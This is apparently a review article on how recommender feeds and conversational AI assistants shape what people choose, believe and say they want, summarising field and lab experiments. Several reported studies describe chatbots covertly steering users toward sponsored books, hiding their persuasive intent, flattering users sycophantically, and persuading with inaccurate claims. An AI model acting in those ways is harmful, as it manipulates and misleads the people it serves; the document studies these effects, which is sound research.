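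Afterwards, people rated how warmly they felt about supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees higher than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees lower than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts caused them. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

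The two effects were about the same size, although the changes in exposure were very different. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of people's feeds at the start. The extension removed almost ten posts in every hundred in one experiment and added only two or three in the other. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, perhaps because people usually scroll past what they are used to. The intervals are wide, so the similarity could also be a coincidence.

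Emotions changed for a shorter time. In small surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower out of 100 than their control group did, while those who saw more rated it about five points higher than theirs. In the survey after the trial, neither group's reported emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

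### Six months of different feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, they changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to the usual feeds or to one of five new ranking algorithms. Some algorithms promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that would appeal to both parties. Others added news from credible outlets, or posts that challenge stereotypes, such as one in which a liberal takes a conservative position.

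Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as they felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own.

This effect is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers tested ten primary outcomes. Even if nothing had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the direction of less polarisation, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group. An earlier, similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues is a better reason to believe the result. The true effect of such a feed could be larger than the estimate, because participants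 still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones.

Two of the algorithms individually had significant effects on polarisation. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, so any effect it had on their feelings about the parties probably didn't come from learning facts that the survey tested.

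People's behavior and their reports didn't always change in the same direction. They spent about 20 seconds more a day on X, but as a whole the group reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 standard deviations) on social media. The decline was largest for the feeds that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant to read, and that these feeds may have replaced posts people valued. A company that looked only at time spent on X would have concluded that people preferred the new feeds.

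### Why do the political trials disagree?

The trials' results differ partly because they changed different amounts of the relevant content. The chronological feed on Facebook removed one or two uncivil posts in every hundred, while Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten hostile ones, for people selected because their feeds were political. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre España, an expert says that adjusting how much people see from each side often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns that Piccardi's trial ran during a heated election campaign and measured only short-term effects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to calmer times.

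Longer interventions didn't produce larger effects in these experiments. Feelings about the political parties changed after a week with fewer hostile posts, but not detectably after three months without Facebook's algorithm. Six months of new ranking algorithms didn't have a larger effect than that week, although the feeds and measures differed.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly one side, and "rabbit holes", which lead to more and more extreme videos. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. People watched for only 23 minutes on average before the survey, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments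 on YouTube*. The experiments therefore count against the idea that a single session changes people's politics, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a year of such sessions.

The timing of the question can matter as much as the length of exposure. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users said how they felt about each political side straight after reading each post. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. Guess and colleagues asked about people's feelings in general, weeks or months after the feed had changed. Both results can be true if a post's effect lasts for a few minutes and then wears off, as the anger did on X.

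The trials also measured different attitudes. Opinions about a criminal investigation or a foreign war can change with a few weeks of news, while party loyalty usually goes back years. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on those opinions but none on party loyalty. The null results therefore may not apply to shopping or music. Someone who has never heard a particular kind of jazz has no existing loyalty to it or against it, so their stated taste may be much easier to change than their politics.

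Finally, all these trials changed the feeds of a small share of users. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people would adapt their posts to what the new algorithm promoted, which would change what readers see. Stray and colleagues expect this adaptation to make helpful changes more effective. It could also make harmful changes worse, and comparing individual users with one another can't detect its effect.

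### A campaign that taught a recommender something

In the political trials, researchers changed the feed and measured how people responded. But most recommenders also learn from people's responses, so even a brief change to the feed may alter what the recommender shows later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found signs of this on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users.

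For about a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had received one of the videos, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

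Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that was supposed to sleep more, and total use was 2.18% higher. They treated each day as separate evidence, although a person's use tends to be similar from day to day. Even if each person's use had been identical every day, the confidence interval for the late-night increase would widen only to about 12.5% to 17%, so chance doesn't explain the increase. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

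According to the researchers, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, the error went uncorrected. The sleep reminders gave it new evidence, and it began to recommend more of what these people enjoyed. Denrell described the same problem of uncorrected first impressions, but here the recommender made the mistake, and the users may have known their own tastes all along.

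Several findings fit this account. After the campaign, recommendations shifted towards categories, such as games and anime, that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, which suggests it was choosing better videos within each. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

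But Luo and colleagues inferred the retraining from these patterns and didn't observe it. The shifts between categories were also tiny. Celebrity entertainment gained about three videos in every 10,000 recommendations during the campaign, and games gained about 15, which seems too small a change to make many people stay up later. Better choices within categories might account for more of the increase. Some of the shift could even result from the extra viewing. The researchers measured each category's share over whole days, so if people watch more games and anime late at night, staying up later would raise those shares by itself.

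The trial also measured only behaviour. Luo and colleagues didn't ask people what they liked, whether they were glad to have stayed up, or how they felt the next morning. A user might have enjoyed every video and still wanted to go to bed. A platform that measures preference by viewing will conclude that the campaign showed what people really wanted, but the same people might say in a survey that they wanted more sleep.

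In the political trials too, when a browser extension moves posts up a feed, people click on some of them, and the platform's own algorithm can learn from those clicks. By the fifth month of such a trial, what people see may therefore differ from what the researchers designed.

### Do recommendations narrow what people consume?

A recommender that learns from behavior it has influenced could gradually reduce the range of things people buy or listen to. Studies of real users have had mixed results. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues cite research in which recommendations widened each person's range while concentrating overall demand on fewer products. They also cite two 2020 papers, by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues, in which recommendations reduced the diversity of people's listening.

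Barlacchi and colleagues used a simulation to look for the source of the disagreement. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user either chose an item from a list of recommendations or chose one independently. The recommender retrained at regular intervals on all users' choices. The researchers varied how often users followed the recommendations and tried a range of common recommender designs.

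At the end of the simulation, people who followed more recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption than those who followed fewer. But when the researchers held fixed how often people followed recommendations and tracked the same people over time, variety declined under every design. Suppose frequent followers go from 60 artists a month to 50, and occasional followers go from 50 to 40. Comparing the two groups only at the end would make recommendations appear to broaden listening, even though both groups' listening had narrowed.

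The simulation doesn't show that recommendations caused the narrowing. How often people followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on how that variety changed over time. The rule for independent choices may have caused some of the narrowing, because it drew 80% of the options from items that were already popular or that the person had chosen before. A real trial would need a group without recommendations to measure how much people narrow their habits on their own.

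In politics, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that was personalised and rewarded engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme items and divided the audience further. As on the video platform, the outcome measured was what people consumed, which depends partly on what was easiest to find.

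Only one of these studies of consumption, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, connects a narrower range to what people say they like.

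## Do conversational assistants change what users choose and say they want?

A feed affects people mainly through what it shows them and where. A conversational assistant also describes the options and argues for some of them. The assistants in Jiang and colleagues' study readily did both when they had a hidden sales goal, but their customers were scripted. Other researchers have tested real people as they shopped for books or clothes, wrote essays or discussed politics. An assistant can influence them through what it selects, which is the structure of exposure, or how it words things, which is part of the content of exposure.

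### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle books, priced from $2.99 to $10, taken from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good and as relevant as the rest, so people would have picked one about 20% of the time without any steering.

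Some participants used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It retrieved five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first. In the neutral version of the chatbot, the books kept their catalogue descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these also warned people beforehand and labelled the books "Sponsored". In another, the researchers also told the model to hide its intent.

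| Version | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral text | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with concealed persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

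Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias with open persuasion and 14.6% with concealed persuasion, although those who did usually named the right books. The five models did not differ significantly in any version.

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not by itself clearly change how often users chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that rate by 34 percentage points. The search tool and layout stayed the same, so the main difference was the chatbot's wording. The experiment was a weaker test of how choosing which books to show affects users' choices, because each sponsored book appeared beside four others. If the chatbot had shown only sponsored books, every book chosen would have been sponsored, even if it had persuaded no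 one.

The persuading chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language, and wrote 67 more words about them on average than about the others. They were also much more likely to connect a sponsored book to what the person had said they liked. Outright false praise was rare. The chatbots attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and both techniques predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. Making the alternatives less appealing may therefore have mattered more than promoting the sponsored book. But the models chose their own techniques, and may have used more of them on people who were easy to persuade. Superlatives were also so common that there was little variation from which to measure their effect.

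The models personalised less and described the other books more fully when the researchers told them to conceal their intent. A seller who wants to go unnoticed therefore gives up some influence, but concealed persuasion still swayed far more people than placement did.

### Did people value the books they were steered to?

After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences among the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots actually convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

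The test supports a weaker version of this. Persuasion swayed about 34% of people. If none of them had thought their book worth a dollar, the share of people who kept their books would have fallen by about 12 points, and the researchers would probably have detected that with groups of 400. If they had kept their books half as often as other people, the share would have fallen by about 6 points, which the researchers could easily have missed. The test also misses changes in value that don't cross one dollar. For example, someone steered from a book they would have valued at $6 to one they value at $3 would keep either.

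The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again whether to keep their book. The share who kept it fell by about 5 points in each persuasion version, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. The drop in the persuasion versions equaled roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book. They may have come to think less of the book, or they may have given it up because they resented the manipulation.

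Nobody had read the book they chose, so all these decisions rest on people's estimates of how much they would like it. Persuasion raised their estimates of the sponsored books relative to the alternatives, and most of those estimates held after people were offered a dollar and told the truth about the experiment. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it within a month. The experiment covered one session and one kind of product, so it can't show whether people would enjoy the books, whether their taste in books changed, or whether they would still want the same book a week later.

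The experiment also doesn't show that steering harmed anyone. The screen showed five suitable books and sponsorship was assigned at random, so accepting the sponsored one left readers little worse off on average. Real advertisers might pay to promote books that suit people less well, or might match books to people better than random assignment does.

### Two novels and a T-shirt

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found a similar effect in a simpler setting. They gave 528 people in the UK ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant before they chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers told the assistant to favour one of them by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying.

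About 36% of people would have switched books if the assistant had favoured the other one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 34-point effect above, because this study had no neutral assistant. It combines the effects of favouring each book, and each effect alone must have been smaller unless one of them was zero.

The assistant also influenced the preferences people reported. When they rated each novel from 1 to 7, they found the favoured one 19% more attractive. Both novels were always available, so the assistant steered people mainly through wording, although it also named the favoured novel about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. Everyone had read in the instructions that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, yet 39% didn't think it had tried to influence them. Steering still worked on those who did notice. However,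 the purchase was hypothetical, and people gave their ratings minutes after the chat.

In a laboratory experiment they described for the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. People who shopped with ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than people who used ordinary search. Those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive items spent the most, over a euro more on average than the search group. The items people bought had similar Amazon ratings.

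The products shown and the wording used to present them changed together in this study. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the chatbots favoured well-known and often more expensive brands. The chatbot told to push more expensive items also used slightly more positive and emotional language. Spending rose even with chatbots that had no instructions to steer users, which suggests that product selection played a part. Participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found shopping with them harder, so the extra spending doesn't seem to come from trust.

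Star ratings are a rough guide to quality, though, and weak evidence of whether a particular buyer found one black T-shirt more comfortable than another. An extra euro may or may not have bought something the buyer valued. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask people about their shirts after some weeks of wear.

### When an assistant names a brand

The best evidence so far from outside the laboratory is *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026). Iannelli and Ai work at Scrunch AI, which has an interest in the result because it sells analyses of how assistants influence shoppers. They matched volunteers' browsing records with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They identified cases where an assistant recommended a brand that the person hadn't searched for or visited online in the previous week, then compared the seven days after the conversation with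 similar periods two to four weeks before it.

| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier periods | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's own website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Searches rose by 1.8 points after the assistant mentioned a brand neutrally and by 4.3 points after it recommended one. Across all mentions, the brand's position in the answer made little difference. This suggests that which brands the assistant names and how it describes them both matter, and that being named matters more than being named early.

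People who ask an assistant about running watches are likely to look at running watches whatever it tells them. To check for this, Iannelli and Ai examined brands of the same type that the same answers left out. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, so general interest in the product explains little of the increase for brands the answers mentioned.

An interest in one particular brand is harder to exclude. Someone who has heard friends praise a watch with offline maps might ask the assistant for one, and the assistant would then name the brand that person was already likely to find. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. The concern is real because when they counted every mention of a brand, visits to its website had begun to rise before the conversation. Many of those conversations were about things people already owned. Excluding recent visitors removes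 this problem, but it doesn't remove interest that the data don't record, such as interest prompted by a friend's recommendation. A firm answer would require an assistant that chooses at random which of several suitable brands to name.

The company also doesn't disclose how many people it tracked, and it couldn't see purchases. Even if the whole increase is causal, a search shows only that a name caught someone's attention, and that person may have looked up the watch and decided they didn't want it.

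### Writing with a slanted assistant

Assistants can also influence opinions while people put them into words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw GPT-3's suggestions for continuing their sentences, which the researchers had steered toward one side of the question. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

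In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Measured in standard deviations, the posts shifted more than twice as far as the survey answers, so some people had probably accepted convenient sentences without adopting the opinion.

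The assistant influenced what people wrote from the first sentence, and its influence didn't grow as they continued. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that new arguments don't fully explain the effect. People may also infer what they think from what they write. Few noticed anything wrong with the suggestions. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

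The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case people felt bound by their answers. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. These recollections had also shifted slightly towards the assistant's side, so a user's memory of an earlier opinion is not a reliable baseline.

A larger follow-up study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, over 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a 1-to-5 scale than those who didn't. This held even for people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

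Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. It reports the researchers' explanation that people persuade themselves of a view by writing it. That fits the comparison with ready-made arguments, but not the shift among people who accepted none of the suggestions. They may have absorbed the suggested arguments by reading them or while working out how to reply.

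Both experiments mainly manipulated selection, because the assistant kept offering one side's arguments. But each suggestion was also persuasive text, and people who wrote alone saw no suggestions, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the imbalance from the effect of the arguments themselves. Testing an assistant that offered the same arguments alongside equally good ones from the other side would help show how much the imbalance mattered.

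### Chatbots that argue about politics

The largest experiments test chatbots that openly argue for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, then rated their agreement again. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

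These experiments mainly tested the effect of wording, since every chatbot argued for a fixed position on a statement the person had already read. The chatbots moved opinions by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Some subtler strategies, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

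Information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, but in the bookshop, linking a book to someone's stated tastes was one of the best predictors of their choice. The subject may explain the difference, because a good reason to read a novel depends on the reader far more than a good reason to change a tax does.

Training for persuasion also increased the chatbots' effect on opinions. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot choose the one predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points for open models with little other conversational training, but only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method to make users of a mental-health chatbot return, but they targeted retention rather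 than opinion.

The amount of information chatbots provide also seems to explain why they now persuade people better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the chatbots write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages.

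Claims that persuade people can be false. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the later experiments, when more of a chatbot's claims were wrong, people were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up.

Agreement with a policy statement can't show whether a person's preferences changed or only their beliefs. Someone who supports a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may care about the same things as before but have a different estimate of what the policy would do. That estimate may be better or worse than the old one, depending on the claims. Their preferences would have changed in the strict sense only if they now cared about different outcomes.

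### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can move opinions without taking a position of its own. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated how strongly they held a view on a topic such as gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots.

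Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that chatbots told to validate users made people's opinions more extreme and more certain than ordinary chatbots or a control condition did. People also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less willing to use them again. A company that trained on its users' ratings would therefore have reason to make its chatbot agreeable, and its users' opinions would grow further apart even if no one chose which way to push them. An instruction to validate can change both which arguments a chatbot offers and how warmly it words them, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

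Chatbots that agree with users also affect what those users say they want to do in their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with an agreeable chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Some participants responded to written scenarios. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

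According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to criticise the user politely, so it wasn't neutral. As with the two Murakami novels, the result shows the difference between two kinds of influence. Part of that difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than agreement making them less willing. The user described the conflict and the chatbot only judged it, so the experiment mainly varied the chatbot's wording.

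### Do labels and warnings help?

Telling people about the hidden steering in the bookshop clearly left most of its influence in place, though it may well have helped a little. People chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time without a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and 55.5% of the time with them. This drop wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, the interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The two figures also come from separate rounds, in January and February 2026, so some of the difference could reflect who took part.

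Even with labels, people's average detection score was 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the chatbot's descriptions. The chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some readers may also have noticed the label and still wanted the book, which isn't a mistake.

Warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people about the bias before or after the task and "nothing helped".

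One kind of warning did reduce persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT tried to persuade participants to accept a consensus view among economists that they disagreed with. It was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data leaned towards the other political party. This warning named an opponent, whereas readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label whose interests conflict with theirs or how. But participants may have resisted out of party loyalty rather than because they judged the arguments more carefully. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the expert view, so the warning also protected participants' misconceptions.

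### How long do the effects last?

Most of these findings come from questions asked close in time to the conversation. The bookshop, Murakami and 2023 writing experiments took place in one sitting, and Cheng and colleagues asked about people's intentions at the end of their experiment. The brand study followed people for a week, but recorded only what they visited and searched for.

The political experiments also tested whether the effects lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Participants in the debating experiments were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from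 zero.

The effects on behaviour faded as well. In another of the team's experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to a chatbot and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

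A small effect that survives for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But because the effect declines, a rating taken right after a chat greatly overstates the lasting change in someone's opinion. This may not matter to a shop, since the customer has already paid by the time the effect fades. For opinions, much depends on how often the conversation is repeated. Daily use of an assistant might renew the effect before it disappears, or people might grow used to the assistant's arguments and discount them.

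## Is it the structure of exposure or its content that carries the effect?

To test exposure structure by itself, an experimenter would show everyone the same items, described in the same words, and vary only how often the items appear, their order, or which items appear together. For example, two groups could read the same ten descriptions of headphones. One group would see a wired pair every day and a wireless pair once a week, and the other group would see the opposite. If the first group later rated the wired pair higher than the second group did, the schedule would be the reason. To test content, the experimenter would keep the schedule the same and change the descriptions.

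Even a test like this, which changes only the structure of exposure, can give the two groups different information. People don't read everything on a page, so a new order may lead them to read different descriptions. They may also draw conclusions from the schedule. Someone who sees the wired pair every day may suppose that it is popular, or that the software picked it to suit them.

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues was a fairly clean test of content, because the layout stayed the same while the chatbot's instructions changed. Clean tests of structure are rarer, and most were done in psychology laboratories. The closest to a clean test in daily life took place on a film site.

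### Seeing a film and having it recommended

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the effect of showing people a film from the effect of recommending it. They worked with MovieLens, a free site that predicts how its users would rate films they haven't seen. A university research group runs the site and neither sells nor streams films, so the group has no commercial reason to favour some films over others.

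For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three films ranked next to each other. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. This gave each user three sets of 250 films that should have suited them about equally well. The analysis covers 1,006 users, whom the researchers followed for about six months in 2021.

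During that time, only films from the recommendation set could appear among the eight "top picks" at the top of a user's home page. Each day a user visited, the researchers also asked them about ten films from the recommendation and exposure-only sets. These questions showed a film's poster and title but not its predicted rating, and users couldn't click through to learn more. The experiment gave the exposure-only films no other exposure, and it gave the control films none at all.

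Because people watched the films elsewhere, the researchers had to rely on what users reported. Their strict measure counts a film if the user rated it after saying they hadn't seen it, or gave a viewing date that fell within the trial. Their looser measure counts every new rating. The figures below cover the trios in which the researchers had asked about or recommended at least one film.

| | Strict measure | Any new rating |
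|---|---|---|
| Control films watched | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Added by exposure | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Added by recommendation, beyond exposure | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Recommended films watched | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Recommendation added nine times as much to viewing as exposure did on the strict measure, but only slightly more on the looser one. The looser measure probably exaggerates the effect of exposure, because users who said they had already seen a film were asked to rate it, even if they had seen it years before. When the researchers looked only at films they had asked users about, recommendation raised viewing by 1.2 points on both measures.

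It is less clear whether information caused the extra viewing. Recommended films appeared on the home page, sometimes on several visits, while exposure-only films appeared briefly in a questionnaire. Recommended films also came with a predicted rating and a link to a trailer and synopsis. So recommendation changed the structure of exposure as well as its content. A cleaner comparison would have shown the exposure-only films on the home page equally often, in a row labelled as a random selection.

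### Did the recommendations change what people expected?

Aridor and colleagues asked users how many stars they expected to give each unseen film and how certain they were. They repeated the questions about some films at the user's next visit, which let them compare expectations before and after a recommendation. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) explains that both answers are necessary because ordinary use of a site produces ratings of films people have seen, but no record of what they expect from films they haven't seen.

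People were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected. Those who were as uncertain as the scale allowed were about three percentage points less likely to watch than those who were fully certain.

On average, though, recommending a film changed neither its expected rating nor people's certainty about it. Recommendations had a detectable effect only when people had been very uncertain beforehand, and it was small. For someone at the top of the uncertainty scale, the estimates imply that the expected rating moved about 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction and that uncertainty fell by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. If expectations affect viewing as strongly as the correlations suggest, these changes would raise viewing by about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with the 1.2-point increase that recommendation produced.

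The researchers point out that their test understates the effect on beliefs, because people whom a recommendation persuaded to watch a film straight away could no longer say what they expected from it. The second round of questions therefore missed the people who had changed their minds most, which may account for some of the gap. There is still good evidence that recommendations led people to watch films, but weaker evidence that they did so by changing what people expected. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, concludes more firmly that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. Everyone in the experiment had already rated more than 100 films, so the effect might be larger among newcomers.

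Recommendations also led people to look for information themselves. Among films the researchers had asked about, recommending a film raised the chance that the user later opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. Exposure alone had no effect on this. Opening a page was associated with an expected rating 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction, but people chose which pages to open, so the page may not have caused the whole difference.

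The experiment also offers some evidence on how experience with one film affects opinions of others. The researchers used 1,128 tags to calculate how similar any two films were. People were more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched, but not measurably more certain about films that resembled ones the site had recommended. The estimate for recommendations is precise enough to rule out an effect as strong as that of watching for the same difference in similarity. However, the recommendations covered only a few months, while the measure of watching included everything a person had ever rated.

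This pattern fits a central assumption of Della Lena and colleagues, that people learn about their tastes by consuming things, not by seeing them offered. But the researchers who found the pattern didn't control what people watched. Someone who loves crime films will probably watch many of them and also read about the ones they haven't seen, and that reading would make them more certain about crime films even if watching had no effect.

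MovieLens users normally watch a film once, and nobody varied which features appeared together in the films they watched. So the experiment can't show whether correlated exposure leads people to misjudge their tastes.

### Repetition

Psychologists have studied repetition with the content held fixed. In a typical experiment, people see some unfamiliar pictures or words more often than others, then rate how much they like each one. They tend to prefer the ones they have seen more often, a result called the mere exposure effect.

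Across 268 estimated curves from 81 articles, liking rose with repetition at first and later fell. This inverted U appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard, so it may not apply to songs that a music service repeats. It also depended on how long each exposure lasted, and it appeared when people gave their ratings after all the exposures.

Repetition has a larger effect when many items appear in the same presentation than when each appears separately. The effect may therefore depend on how often an item appears relative to the others, not only on its total appearances. If so, a shopping assistant that mentioned one brand in every conversation would have more effect by occasionally mentioning rivals too.

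The effect has several possible explanations, and they have different implications for a user's report. People may find a familiar item easier to take in and enjoy that ease, in which case their liking really has changed. They may start out wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens. Or they may take seeing something often as evidence that it is safe or good, in which case they might drop that conclusion if they learned that the items were chosen at random.

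### Pairing

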